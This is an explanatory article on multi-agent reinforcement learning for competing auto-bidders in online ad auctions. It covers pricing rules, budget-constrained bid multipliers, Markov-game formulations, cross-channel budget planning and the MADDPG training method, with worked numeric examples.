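# Multi-agent reinforcement learning for competing bidders in online advertising auctions

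## Background: ad auctions, automated bidders and reinforcement learning

Search engines, shopping sites and other online platforms sell much of their advertising space by auction. Each auction sells an impression, which is one opportunity to show an ad to one user. A busy platform holds an auction every time a page loads. Advertisers can't follow that many auctions by hand, so they increasingly use auto-bidders, software agents that set bids given only a goal and a budget. One way to build an auto-bidder is reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which an agent improves by trial and error. Multi-agent reinforcement learning trains several agents whose choices affect one another's results, as happens when auto-bidders compete for the same impressions.

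### From page load to payment

Taobao, Alibaba's Chinese shopping site, is a well-documented case. Most of its advertisers are merchants who also sell on the site. Jin, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Real-Time Bidding with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Display Advertising*, describe what happens when a shopper opens a Taobao page. The system first searches all the ads for those that suit the shopper's past behaviour and whose advertisers want to reach such shoppers. This step, known as recall, typically leaves hundreds of candidates. For each candidate, a prediction engine then estimates the chance that the shopper clicks the ad (the predicted click-through rate, or pCTR) and the chance that a shopper who has clicked goes on to buy (the predicted conversion rate, or pCVR).

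Merchants on Taobao bid an amount per click, and the platform ranks the candidate ads by bid times pCTR. This product is the payment the platform could expect from showing the ad if it charged the full bid. Ranking by bid alone would favour high bidders even if shoppers were unlikely to click their ads. The platform shows the top-ranked ads and charges a merchant only if the shopper clicks, deducting the price of the click from the merchant's remaining budget. A merchant whose budget has run out takes no part in later auctions.

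A merchant can use the same two predictions to estimate what an impression is worth. If a product sells for ¥200, with a pCTR of 5% and a pCVR of 2%, the expected sales are 0.05 × 0.02 × ¥200 = ¥0.20 per impression and ¥4 per click. Because pCTR and pCVR are a model's forecasts, any error in them affects the bid directly.

Advertisers on search engines compete for particular search terms and typically pay by the click, according to *Strategic market status investigation into Google's general search services* (2025), a decision by the CMA, Britain's competition regulator. In 2024, more than 200,000 firms in the UK spent over £10 billion on Google search ads.

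### Three pricing rules

Suppose that three advertisers want two slots on a page.

| Advertiser | Bid per click | pCTR | Bid × pCTR | Price per click, first-price | Price per click, GSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | ¥2.00 | 5% | 0.10 | ¥2.00 | ¥1.80 |
| B | ¥3.00 | 3% | 0.09 | ¥3.00 | ¥1.33 |
| C | ¥1.00 | 4% | 0.04 | no slot | no slot |

A ranks above B despite its lower bid because shoppers are more likely to click A's ad. Under a first-price rule, each winner pays its own bid. In a second-price auction for a single slot, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. If the platform ranks by bid times pCTR, A pays just enough per click to match B's score, which is B's score divided by A's pCTR, or 0.09 / 0.05 = ¥1.80. The generalised second-price auction (GSP) extends this rule to several slots by charging each winner according to the score of the advertiser one place below,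 so B pays 0.04 / 0.03 = ¥1.33.

Under the second-price rule, a bidder's best policy is to bid its true value, whatever the others do. Economists call such an auction truthful. Suppose a click is worth exactly ¥2.00 to A. B's score sets the price, so A's bid determines only whether A wins. If A bids more than ¥2.00, the only extra clicks it can win are ones that cost more than ¥2.00, and if it bids less, it can only lose clicks that were worth buying.

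GSP with several slots does not have this property. If A bids truthfully, it wins the top slot and gains (2.00 − 1.80) × 0.05 = ¥0.01 per impression. If the second slot draws half as many clicks, A could instead bid ¥1.50, drop below B, pay ¥0.80 per click and gain 1.20 × 0.025 = ¥0.03. A truthful bid is even worse under the first-price rule, because a winner who bids its full value gains nothing.

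All three rules have been used in practice. *Explaining first price* (Rijo, 2026) traces the first-price rule to the keyword auctions that the search company GoTo launched in 1997, where advertisers revised their bids as often as the system allowed and prices cycled. Google introduced GSP for search ads in 2002. Display advertising later moved to first-price auctions. In 2019 Google adopted them for the display and video space it sells for publishers, but left Search unchanged. Research on auto-bidding has mostly continued to use second-price and GSP auctions. *Auto-Bidding with Disentangled Advertiser Profiles and Train-Free Adaptation* (2026) still describes the second-price mechanism as "widely adopted", and Alibaba's work on learned bidding uses GSP.

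### Why a budget changes the best bid

A budget links auctions that the case for truthful bidding treats as separate, because money spent on one impression can't be spent on later ones. For example, an advertiser with a budget of ¥10 might face three impressions in sequence, each worth ¥10 to it, with prices of ¥9, ¥4 and ¥5. If it bids truthfully at ¥10, it wins the first impression and has only ¥1 left, which is too little to buy either of the others. If it bids ¥5.50 each time, it loses the first impression but wins the other two for ¥9 in total.

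Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and colleagues (2024), in *Auto-bidding and Auctions in Online Advertising*, a survey by researchers at Google, give the general rule. Let impression j have value v_j and price p_j, and let the advertiser want the largest total of value minus payment while spending at most B. Now put an extra charge α on every unit of money spent, to stand for what that money could have bought elsewhere. An impression is then worth buying only if v_j exceeds (1 + α)p_j, or in other words if p_j is below v_j / (1 + α). In a second-price auction the advertiser can buy exactly those impressions by bidding

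b_j = v_j / (1 + α).

When the budget is ample, α is zero and the agent bids truthfully. A tighter budget raises α and shrinks every bid in the same proportion. The agent calculates each bid by multiplying the impression's estimated value by 1 / (1 + α), called the bid multiplier. For an advertiser who wants to get the most value from the budget and places no value on leftover money, the multiplier is 1 / α, which can exceed one.

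One number can thus replace a separate decision for each of a million impressions, and platforms use this heavily. *Revenue Guarantees in Autobidding Platforms* (2026) describes giving each advertiser a multiplier between 0 and 1 as a dominant way to implement auto-bidding. But the result that one multiplier is enough depends on the auction being truthful. *Non-uniform Bid-scaling and Equilibria for Different Auctions* (2023) points out that in first-price and GSP auctions, using different multipliers for different auctions may do much better than using one. *AuctionNet* (Su, Huo and colleagues, 2024), a simulated ad market from Alibaba and Peking University, nevertheless gives each agent one multiplier per time step in a GSP auction with several slots. Because of this common simplification, even a perfectly trained agent of this kind may not bid as well as the auction allows.

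The right α depends on prices that nobody knows in advance. A simple method, which Aggarwal and colleagues credit to Balseiro and Gur, adjusts α after each auction. If the advertiser has just paid more than B/m, its average budget per auction over m auctions, α rises a little and later bids fall; if it has paid less, α falls. Under this rule, the total shortfall against the best plan in hindsight grows only with the square root of m, so the average shortfall per auction shrinks as m grows. This guarantee assumes that each pair of value and price is drawn independently from one fixed distribution, which is not the case when rivals adjust their own bids in response.

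### What the advertiser hands over, and to whom

With the oldest auto-bidding product, the advertiser sets a daily budget and the keywords to target, and the software bids to get as many clicks as possible within that budget. Newer products add a target. With a target cost per acquisition, the advertiser sets the highest average price it will pay for a sale or a sign-up. A target return on ad spend also accounts for how much each sale is worth, by requiring the total value won to be at least some multiple τ of the total payment. Aggarwal and colleagues note that many advertisers prefer such goals to the economist's usual aim of maximizing value minus payment, because that aim requires putting a money value on a click, which can be hard.

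Either an outside firm or the platform itself can run the auto-bidder. On the open web, a publisher offers a slot through one intermediary, an exchange holds the auction, and competing firms known as demand-side platforms bid on advertisers' behalf. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) reports that Meta and Google now show ads within their own products, hold the auctions themselves and have replaced much of what demand-side platforms did. Taobao's merchants set bids by hand but authorise the platform to adjust them within a range, which reached 90% in either direction in the experiments of Jin and colleagues.

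A platform that bids for advertisers sells the impressions and also decides how much those advertisers offer for them. The bidding problem can explicitly include the platform's own revenue. *PlatformBid* (2026), a benchmark for bidding methods that platforms operate, gives one example of such a constraint, which is that total platform revenue must not fall below its level under a baseline bidding strategy. A platform can also change the behaviour of many bidders at once. Google's *Changes to target based bid strategies* announced that cost and return targets would be handled differently from 17 August 2026, which affects some campaigns limited by their budgets.

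Figures on the adoption of automated bidding are incomplete. In a survey of 2,020 marketers in 25 countries by the measurement company DoubleVerify, the share using third-party AI bidding rose from 42% to 50% (Rijo, 2026, *Marketers still spend 10 hours a week on manual optimization, DV finds*). This excludes the platforms' own auto-bidders, which are probably more widely used. For those, Google's *Setting Smarter Search Bids* reports that more than 80% of the company's advertisers use automated bidding, but the figure comes from internal data for March and April 2021.

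Google also advertises that its system sets a new bid for every auction, whereas *PlatformBid* describes updates at intervals such as 30 minutes. These descriptions are compatible because the estimated value changes with each impression, in milliseconds, while the multiplier can stay fixed for half an hour. A learning agent usually controls the multiplier.

### Reinforcement learning for one bidder

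An agent that resets its multiplier every half hour makes 48 decisions a day, and each one affects later ones by changing how much of the budget is left. Reinforcement learning describes such a sequence in terms of states, actions and rewards. At each step the agent is in a state, which for a bidder might include the money left, the time left and recent prices. It takes an action, here choosing a multiplier, and receives a reward, such as the value of the impressions it wins in that half hour. The state then changes because time has passed and the budget has shrunk. A policy is the rule that turns states into actions.

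The agent's goal is to maximize the expected sum of rewards over the whole period, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. In a one-day campaign, a γ close to 1 makes sense because a sale in the evening is worth as much to the merchant as one in the morning.

Most of the methods are based on the Q function. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) defines Q(s, a) as the expected discounted return from taking action a in state s and following a given policy afterwards. For a bidder, Q captures the same trade-off as α above, because a high multiplier brings more reward now but leaves less money for later. The agent can learn Q from experience because the value of one step must agree with the reward plus the discounted value of the next. Suppose the agent's current estimate is 70, and it then collects a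 reward of 12 and values its new state at 50. With γ = 0.99, the reward plus the discounted value is 12 + 0.99 × 50 = 61.5, so the agent lowers its estimate towards 61.5.

The main attraction of this procedure for advertising is that it needs only a record of what happened, not a formula for how the market responds to a bid. However, it is less reliable. Rawat warns that the algorithms are sensitive to their settings and can end up with a poor policy without any outward sign.

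A multiplier can take any value in a range, so an agent cannot list its actions and pick the one with the highest Q. Actor-critic methods use two neural networks instead. The actor turns the agent's observations into a bid, and the critic estimates Q. Training adjusts the actor's parameters in the direction that raises the critic's estimate. After training, the actor can bid without the critic.

Two other techniques keep training stable. A replay memory stores past steps, each with its state, action, reward and next state, and the critic trains on random samples of them. This lets the agent reuse scarce data and avoids long runs of nearly identical examples. A target network, which is a slowly changing copy of the critic, supplies the value of the next state (the 50 in the example), so that the critic's training target does not jump with each update.

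### When the rivals learn too

A replay memory is useful only while old experience still reflects the market. Jin and colleagues observe that earlier work on learned bidding served a single advertiser and treated its competitors as part of the environment. This is reasonable if the competitors' bidding strategies stay fixed. If the competitors are also learning, a multiplier that won cheap impressions last week may win none today, even though the agent's own state is unchanged.

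In game theory, a natural stable outcome for such a contest is a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies, one for each agent, in which no agent can gain by changing only its own policy. There may be more than one equilibrium, and an equilibrium may not be good for the agents as a group.

Jin and colleagues describe how merchants on Taobao could compete so hard in the early auctions that many run out of money, leaving later impressions to whoever still has budget, however poor the match with the shopper. Auto-bidders also may not reach an equilibrium. Earlier work found that even simple bidding rules can fail to settle, and *Chaos in Autobidding Auctions* (2026) takes up that problem. For one bidder in a steady market, theory offers a formula for the bid and a guarantee for the method of finding it. That leaves the question of what happens to bids, prices and the division of impressions when every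 rival is learning too.

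## The bidding contest as a Markov game: budgets, bids and payoffs

When every bidder is learning, a model of the market has to include all of them. Researchers usually use a Markov game, which extends the states, actions and rewards of reinforcement learning to several players. At each step the market is in a state s. The game is "partially observable" because each agent i sees only part of this state, an observation o_i, which its policy turns into an action a_i. The state and the actions of all n agents together determine each agent's reward, r_i(s, a_1, …, a_n), and the probability of each possible next state, P(s′ | s, a_1, …, a_n). "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and actions. Each agent tries to maximize its own expected sum of discounted rewards.

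### The elements of an auction game

Wen, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *A Cooperative-Competitive Multi-Agent Framework for Auto-bidding in Online Advertising*, a paper from Alibaba and two Chinese universities, fill in this definition for advertisers who want the most value from a fixed budget. One step of their game is one impression, sold in a second-price auction. If T impressions arrive in a day, the elements for one agent at step t are:

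- Observation: (B_t, v_t, T − t), which is the money left, the value of the impression on sale and the number of steps left.
- Action: a bid b_t.
- Reward: v_t if the bid wins, zero otherwise.
- Transition: B_{t+1} = B_t − p_t x_t, where p_t is the second-highest bid and x_t is 1 if the agent wins and 0 if it loses. A new impression then arrives, with a new value.

Suppose an agent has ¥20 left with 100 steps to go, and the impression on sale is worth ¥3 to it. It bids ¥2.50 and the best rival bids ¥2. The agent wins, pays ¥2 and moves on with ¥18 and 99 steps left. Its reward is 3, the full value of the impression, because the payment is not subtracted. Spending matters to the agent only because it leaves less budget for later impressions, so on the last impression of the day its best bid is its entire remaining budget.

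The state must include the remaining budget, or the game would not be Markov. An agent with ¥500 left and an agent with ¥5 left may face the same impression at the same hour, but the first can spend far more on later impressions.

Wen and colleagues force the bid to zero once the budget is spent. An agent can still overspend on its last win, because with ¥1 left it could bid ¥3, win at a price of ¥2 and end the day ¥1 over budget. In *Coordinated Dynamic Bidding in Repeated Second-Price Auctions with Budgets* (2023), Chen, Wang and colleagues cap every bid at the remaining budget. This prevents overspending because the winner of a second-price auction never pays more than its own bid.

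Other researchers apply the same definition differently. The table compares Wen and colleagues' game with two others from Alibaba: the one underlying the AuctionNet simulator and the earlier one that Jin and colleagues built for Taobao.

| | Wen and colleagues | Su and colleagues (AuctionNet) | Jin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent sees | Own budget, value of the current impression, steps left | Own budget, features and values of all impressions in the step | Spending and sales so far of every group of merchants, features of the shopper |
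| Action | One bid for one impression | One multiplier for all impressions in the step | A percentage change to the merchant's own bid |
| Reward | Value of the impression, if won | Total value won in the step | Sales that the agent's ads bring in |
| What changes afterwards | Budget falls by the payment | Budget falls by all payments in the step | Totals of spending and sales grow |

An agent that sets a bid for every impression can in principle learn any relation between value and bid, but it has to learn it from individual wins and losses. AuctionNet's agents have much less to learn, because their action is defined so that bids are proportional to value.

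The games also differ in what an agent knows about its rivals. Wen and colleagues leave rivals' budgets out of the observation, and Su and colleagues note that an agent may not know them. Jin and colleagues include all agents' spending in the state so that each agent can judge how strong the competition is. A platform can supply this information because it runs all the auto-bidders, but an outside firm that bids for one advertiser cannot see its competitors' accounts.

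### How a budget ties auctions and rivals together

A budget links each auction to later ones and also links competing bidders, because an agent can affect later prices by making a competitor spend some of its budget now.

Suppose bidders A and B compete for two impressions sold one after the other in second-price auctions. B values each at ¥5, has ¥5 in total, and bids its value or its remaining budget, whichever is lower. A values each at ¥4 and has ¥10. If A stays out of the first auction, B wins it for nothing and can still bid ¥5 in the second, which is more than the impression is worth to A. If A bids ¥4 in the first auction, B still wins but pays ¥4, which leaves it with ¥1, and A wins the second impression for ¥1. A's losing bid cuts the price it faces in the second auction from ¥5 to ¥1, whereas without budgets a losing bid would not benefit the loser.

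The example also shows how partial observability makes it harder to plan spending. Just before the second auction, A has ¥10, faces an impression worth ¥4 and has no other auctions to come, whether or not it bid in the first. Its observation, as Wen and colleagues define it, is the same in both cases, yet the price is ¥5 in one and ¥1 in the other. A bid of ¥4 is right either way, but an agent that must decide earlier in the day how much money to save needs to know which price to expect, and that depends on a budget it cannot see.

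### Why the best bid is a multiple of value

Under the proportional rule, an advertiser who wants the most value from its budget B bids v_j / α for impression j, where v_j is the impression's value and α is the charge on each unit of money spent. The rule comes from the knapsack problem of packing the most valuable set of items into a bag of limited size. Let p_j be the price of impression j, and let x_j be 1 if the advertiser buys it and 0 if not. The advertiser maximizes Σ v_j x_j subject to Σ p_j x_j ≤ B.

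The Lagrangian method replaces the hard limit with the charge α:

L = Σ v_j x_j + α(B − Σ p_j x_j) = αB + Σ x_j (v_j − αp_j).

The form on the right has a separate term for each impression, so once α is fixed, the advertiser can decide on each impression separately and should buy it if p_j is below v_j / α. In a second-price auction, a bid of v_j / α wins exactly those impressions. The best α is roughly the lowest one that keeps total spending within the budget.

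In *The Second-Price Knapsack Problem*, Amar and Renegar (2018) conclude that some fixed multiplier always comes within one impression's value of the optimum. If the advertiser could buy fractions of impressions, it would rank them by value per unit of money, v_j / p_j, and buy from the top until the budget ran out, taking only part of the last one. Since real impressions are indivisible, it has to leave that last one out and loses at most the value of one impression. This loss is negligible if the budget covers thousands of impressions.

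The argument holds only under certain conditions, one of which is that the auction is truthful. *Bidding Agent Design in the LinkedIn Ad Marketplace* (2022) derives the same v / α for second-price auctions and shows that a first-price bidder must bid less. If G(b) is the chance that a bid of b wins and g(b) is the rate at which that chance rises with b, the best first-price bid satisfies b = v / α − G(b) / g(b). When the highest rival bid is uniformly distributed over a range starting at zero, this bid is v / (2α), which is again a multiple of value. For most other distributions of the highest rival bid, the reduction is not proportional to value.

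Rivals' bids must also stay fixed. The Lagrangian splits into separate terms only if the price of one impression does not depend on what the advertiser bid for another, and in the example of A and B it did depend on that. Mou, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Large-Scale Auto-bidding with Nash Equilibrium Constraints*, therefore present the proportional rule as an agent's best response when everyone else's bids are fixed. They add that the best multiplier either uses up the whole budget or reaches the highest value the platform allows. But each agent's spending depends on the others' multipliers, so the agents cannot settle their multipliers one at a time.

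The remaining condition is that each impression is small compared with the budget. Amar and Renegar assume this. For methods that learn the multiplier during the day, they also assume a steady flow of impressions and stable competing bids. They tested one such method on logs from iPinYou, a Chinese company that bids on advertisers' behalf. For advertisers who could afford only a sixteenth of the ads they wanted, it won 25.9% more value on average than adaptive pacing, Balseiro and Gur's method, which adjusts α after every auction. Prices in the logs are fixed, so the test cannot show how either method would perform against rivals that change their bids in response.

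### Three items that break the rule

With only a few large items, the proportional rule can give a poor result. Suppose A has ¥5 and B has ¥10, and they compete for three items in sequence. B bids truthfully. The auction caps each bid at the bidder's remaining budget, and A wins ties.

| Item | Value to A | Value to B | Value to A per ¥1 of B's bid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ¥4 | ¥3 | 1.33 |
| 2 | ¥6 | ¥5 | 1.20 |
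| 3 | ¥2 | ¥5 | 0.40 |

Let A use one multiplier m for all three items. If m is at least 0.75, A bids ¥3 or more for item 1, wins it and pays ¥3. It then has ¥2 left, so it can bid at most ¥2 for each of items 2 and 3 and loses both to B. Its total value is ¥4.

If m is below 0.75, A loses item 1. It bids less than ¥4.50 for item 2 and loses that too. By item 3, A's losing bids have cost B up to ¥7.50, so B may be able to bid only ¥2.50. A still wins nothing, because it bids less than ¥1.50 for item 3.

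With any single multiplier, A can therefore do no better than win item 1, worth ¥4. If A instead skips item 1, it can bid its whole ¥5 on item 2, tie with B and win that item, worth ¥6.

The rule fails because the items are large relative to A's budget and can't be split. B's bids don't cause the failure, since B always outbids A on item 3 and never changes its bids for the other two items. Item 1 offers slightly more value per yuan than item 2, so any multiplier high enough to win item 2 wins item 1 first, and the remaining ¥2 is not enough to buy anything else. If A could buy fractions, it would take item 1 and two-fifths of item 2, for a value of 4 + 0.4 × 6 = ¥6.40. Amar and Renegar's guarantee still holds here, because ¥4 is within one item's value of the optimum, but it is almost uninformative when one item can be worth ¥6.

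The rule works again in a larger market. If there are 1,000 copies of each item, with values that vary slightly from copy to copy, and budgets are 1,000 times as large, a multiplier near 0.83 buys all the copies of item 1 for ¥3,000 and about 400 copies of item 2 with the remaining ¥2,000. The total value is about ¥6,400. Skipping item 1, which was the best plan with three items, would now bring only ¥6,000.

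A learning agent could also solve the small version by changing its multiplier between items, for example from 0.5 for item 1 to 1 for item 2. It would have to expect item 2 before it arrives. The observation in Wen and colleagues' game includes the value of the current impression but not of later ones, so the agent would have to learn from earlier days that a better impression usually follows.

### One budget, several agents

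In research on bidding, "shared budget" has two meanings. It can mean that one agent spreads an advertiser's budget over many auctions, as in the examples so far. That agent sees the balance, and only its own purchases reduce it. It can also mean that several agents draw on the same account. They may run different campaigns for one advertiser, or bid for it in different channels, such as search results, the main feed and video.

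With several agents k drawing on one budget B, the constraint covers their payments together:

Σ_k Σ_t p_{k,t} x_{k,t} ≤ B.

The balance now changes by B_{t+1} = B_t − Σ_k p_{k,t} x_{k,t}, so an agent can lose its money without having bought anything.

Agents that share a budget can overspend it even if each one checks the balance. Suppose ¥10 is left, and a search agent and a feed agent each bid ¥7 at the same moment in different auctions. Each bid is within the balance, but if both win at a price of ¥6 each, the advertiser owes ¥12.

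Agents that share a budget can also leave one another short of money. *Hierarchical Multi-agent Meta-Reinforcement Learning for Cross-channel Bidding* (He, Yu and colleagues, 2024) describes this problem at Meituan, a Chinese platform for food delivery, hotels and travel. Its advertisers can buy ads in several channels from one daily budget, and whichever channel receives a request first bids first. While plenty of budget remains, agents bid high, especially for recommendation and brand ads, which the platform can show without waiting for a user to search. This may leave little for search ads later in the day, even if they would have brought in more customers.

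An agent that learns only from its own clicks has no reason to prevent this, because another agent may spend any money it saves. Under the proportional rule, its α is too low and its bids are too high. The Lagrangian for the joint constraint contains a single α for all the agents, so each should buy an impression only if v / p exceeds that α, wherever the impression appears. The agents therefore need to use the same α, but they do not have to share every decision.

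Chen (2025), in *A Practical Guide to Budget Pacing Algorithms in Digital Advertising*, treats groups of campaigns with a common budget as a routine problem for engineers in this field. A common α is harder to arrange when the channels belong to different companies. *Multi-channel Autobidding with Budget and ROI Constraints* (2023) models an advertiser who cannot control bids and can only give each channel a budget and a target return. Each channel's auto-bidder then does the best it can within those limits, and the advertiser has to work out how to divide its budget among them.

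### Planning budgets across channels

A platform that runs all the channels can use a hierarchy in which a planner divides the budget and bidders spend it. *HiBid* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2023) describes such a system, built for Meituan. Once a day, the planner divides each advertiser's budget among four channels. A bidder then sets a bid for each ad request, between 0.5 and 1.5 times the advertiser's requested cost per click. The bidder is trained with many different values of the penalty on spending so that it can adapt when its allocation changes.

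HiBid's planner also has to account for other advertisers. If it sent everyone's money to the best channel, they would bid up prices there and leave the other channels underused. Wang and colleagues therefore penalise the planner when total spending in a channel moves away from what that channel can normally absorb. When they removed this penalty in a simulation built from Meituan's logs, the cost per click in the best channel rose from 3.65% below the reference level to 6.76% above it. Removing budget allocation altogether turned a 10.93% gain in clicks into a 1.97% loss. In a two-week live test, HiBid brought 11.20% more clicks than the method Meituan was already using, at a 6.63% lower cost per click.

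He and colleagues, some of whom also work at Meituan, go further and treat the four channels as a team of agents. A planner again divides the budget, this time with a diffusion model, which generates an allocation by refining random noise step by step. Each agent bids using only observations from its own channel, but during training the agents learn from a shared estimate of future reward, based on the observations of all four channels and the sum of their rewards.

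He and colleagues tested what that common estimate adds by training the channel agents without it. Clicks hardly changed, going from 9.35% to 9.54% above Meituan's original method. But the cost per click rose from 3.40% below that method to 8.25% above it, and the return on investment fell from 9.80% above to 7.34% below. Agents that learned separately overpaid for clicks, as one would expect if they did not account for how their spending affects their teammates.

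The reward is meant to keep a channel within its allocated budget, but the penalty it subtracts is the cost of a single request minus the channel's whole budget. This discourages expensive purchases but doesn't account for what the channel has already spent. The agent does observe how fast it is spending its budget, so it may still learn to slow down.

A planner that divides the budget only once a day also cannot react if the morning goes badly. *AHBid* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a system from the phone maker OPPO, splits the day into 48 stages and sets a budget and a target cost per click for every channel in each stage. After each stage, the planner replaces its forecasts with the actual results and replans the rest of the day. A simpler controller, not a learned policy, sets the bids. In a two-week live test in August 2025, with 2,360 campaigns on each side and equal budgets, AHBid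 achieved a 13.57% higher return than HiBid. Average budget use rose from 89.7% to 93.5%, so part of the gain probably comes from spending more.

In offline tests, AHBid's advantage depends on whether there are channels to choose between. It beat the best competing method by 8.42% on data from four channels, but by only 0.99% on the AuctionNet data. Yang and colleagues ran each method from 30 random starting points and averaged the best five results, which favors methods whose results vary widely.

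These tests show that planning across channels helps an advertiser when most rivals keep bidding as before. He and colleagues ran their live test on 1% of Meituan's traffic, which is too little to change how the other bidders behave. If every advertiser moved money to the same cheap hours and channels, prices there would rise. Of the three systems, only HiBid explicitly limits total spending in a channel.

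"Hierarchical multi-agent bidding" can also refer to agents that are layers of a single advertiser's bidder and so do not compete for that advertiser's money. In *HOBA* (Wu, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a system from the video platform Kuaishou, a language model sets limits every hour, a second agent chooses among several trained bidding methods every two minutes, and the chosen method sets the bids.

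### Coordinating bidders that keep separate budgets

An agency that bids for several advertisers faces a different problem, because its clients may want the same impressions but each has its own budget and will not pay for another's ads. Chen and colleagues study how such an agency can make every client better off without moving money between them, measuring each client's gain as value minus payment.

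Suppose two of an agency's clients would bid ¥5 and ¥4, and the highest bid from outside the agency is ¥2. If both clients bid, the winner pays ¥4. If the agency enters only the client with the higher bid, that client pays ¥2. The client keeps the ¥2 it saves for later auctions, and the platform loses ¥2 in revenue. Chen and colleagues prove that for any coordinated strategy, there is another that enters at most one client per auction and leaves every client at least as well off.

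The difficulty is choosing which client to enter. The simpler method, coordinated pacing, gives each client its own α, calculates the bid v / (1 + α) for each, and enters the client with the highest bid. After the auction, it adjusts each α according to what the client has spent. If all clients have equal budgets and draw their values from the same distribution, each does better in the long run than it would by bidding alone.

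Coordinated pacing can hurt the weaker of two unequal clients. Chen and colleagues simulated two clients with no outside competition, one of which tended to value impressions more. When the clients bid separately, the stronger one paid the weaker one's bid for each impression it won. This drained its budget and forced it to bid lower, so the weaker client sometimes won. Under coordinated pacing, the stronger client paid nothing, never had to lower its bids and won nearly all the impressions.

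Chen and colleagues' second method, hybrid coordinated pacing, keeps two charges for each client. The agency uses the first to choose whose turn it is to bid, and updates it as if the clients were paying the prices they would face when bidding separately. It uses the second to set the client's bid in the real auction, and updates it based on what the client actually pays. Each client thus gets at least the chances to win that it would have had alone, but at lower prices. Chen and colleagues prove that in the long run no client does worse than under separate bidding, and all but at most one do strictly better.

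The proof assumes that the highest outside bid is drawn independently from a fixed distribution in each auction, so outside bidders cannot react to the agency. It also requires a technical condition on how clients' spending responds to their charges, which Chen and colleagues did not check in their main experiments. Those experiments used simulated outside bids and values from 2.5 million iPinYou records, divided among 5 or 15 simulated clients. Both methods raised the clients' combined gain. Coordinated pacing produced a slightly higher total but spread the gains less evenly and left some clients worse off than if they had bid alone. The paper leaves open whether the gains would persist if outside bidders also adjusted their bids to their budgets.

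## Training with a central critic and bidding separately

When rivals change their bids, an agent's past wins and losses become a poor guide to the value of its own bids. Suppose an impression is worth ¥10 to an agent that bids ¥6, while its only rival bids ¥5 or ¥7 equally often. The reward is the value won, so the agent's bid earns 10 half the time and 0 the other half. A critic given only the agent's bid can at best predict the mean reward, 5. Each reward differs from that prediction by 5, so the variance is 25. If the critic is also given the rival's bid, it can predict 10 when the rival bids ¥5 and 0 when the rival bids ¥7, with no error.

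The first critic's errors would average out if the rival kept bidding the same way. But suppose the rival learns that ¥7 works better and starts to bid it nine times in ten. A bid of ¥6 is now worth only 1 on average, while the results in the agent's replay memory average 5. The first critic keeps overvaluing ¥6 until new results displace the old ones. The critic that sees both bids does not have this problem, because ¥6 still beats ¥5 and loses to ¥7.

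Researchers call this non-stationarity. The auction rules haven't changed, but the market behaves differently from one agent's point of view. Lowe, Wu and colleagues (2017) describe it in *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* using the transition probabilities of a Markov game. The probability of reaching state s′ given only agent i's action, P(s′ | s, a_i), shifts whenever another agent changes its policy. The probability given every agent's action, P(s′ | s, a_1, …, a_N), stays the same, because a policy affects the market only through the actions it produces.

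This argument covers a single step. A critic also estimates later rewards, which depend on rivals' future bids, so even a critic that sees every current bid must be updated as policies change.

Several agents can learn in one simulation without a central critic. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Functional Optimization Reinforcement Learning for Real-Time Bidding*, put four bidders in a simulated second-price auction and trained them as independent learners, each using its own budget, spending rate and win rate. Each agent's memory holds only the last 1,000 steps, which limits how stale the data can become but also gives the agent less to learn from. The experiment compared ways of building a Lagrange multiplier into the agents, so it can't show what a central critic would have added.

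### Pooling information only during training

Centralised training with decentralised execution (CTDE) trains agents with information that they will not have when they act. Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, knows of no formal definition of what this covers, and includes any information or coordination that is available in training but not afterwards. That would include shared network parameters, the other agents' policies and a joint estimate of future reward.

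A platform could instead let one controller choose every bid, but the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of agents. With ten possible multipliers each, three agents have 1,000 joint actions and twenty have 10²⁰. Each agent could also learn alone, without a training phase that pools data, but this brings back the problem of the rival at ¥5 and ¥7. Amato considers CTDE most natural for teams, though competitors can also use it if the training process can access the necessary information.

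Actor-critic methods suit this arrangement because the agent needs only the actor to bid. The critic is used just for training, so its inputs can also include rivals' bids. In plain Q-learning, the agent chooses the action with the highest Q-value, so the Q function needs the same inputs during the auction as in training.

### How MADDPG works

Lowe and colleagues' multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient (MADDPG) extends DDPG, a single-agent method that trains an actor and a critic from a replay memory. DDPG's actor is deterministic, so it returns one action for each observation instead of a set of probabilities. In MADDPG, each agent i has its own actor μ_i and critic Q_i. The actor receives only the agent's own observation o_i, while the critic receives all agents' actions and some information x about the state, such as all agents' observations. Because each critic estimates one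 agent's reward, the agents can have opposing goals, as competing bidders do.

Training reduces the critic's squared error,

L_i = E[(Q_i(x, a_1, …, a_N) − y)²],

where the target value y is the reward plus the discounted value of the next step:

y = r_i + γ Q′_i(x′, a′_1, …, a′_N), with a′_k = μ′_k(o′_k).

Here Q′ and μ′ are the target networks, one for each critic and one for each actor. The actor's parameters θ_i then move in the direction

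∇J_i = E[∇_θi μ_i(o_i) · ∇_ai Q_i(x, a_1, …, a_N)], evaluated at a_i = μ_i(o_i).

The first factor is how the agent's action changes with its parameters, and the second is how the critic's estimate changes with that action.

Suppose three agents bid for three groups of merchants, and each action is a percentage change to the merchants' own bids. One update for agent 1 could go as follows:

1. Draw a past step from the replay memory. It holds the state, the three actions (+20%, −10% and +40%), agent 1's reward of ¥400 in sales, and the next state.
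2. Feed the next state to the three target actors, which return +10%, 0% and +30%.
3. Feed the next state and these actions to agent 1's target critic, which returns 900. With γ = 0.95, the target value is 400 + 0.95 × 900 = 1,255.
4. Compare this with the critic's estimate for the original step, say 1,300. The error is 45, so adjust the critic's parameters to bring its estimate closer to 1,255.
5. Replace agent 1's old action with the one its actor would choose now, say +25%, and leave the rivals' actions as they were. If the critic's estimate rises by 2 for each extra percentage point, adjust the actor to bid slightly higher in this state.
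6. Move each target network a small fraction τ of the way towards the network it copies. With τ = 0.01, a target parameter of 0.500 whose current counterpart is 0.600 becomes 0.501.

In practice the computer averages these corrections over a batch of past steps and repeats the procedure for each agent.

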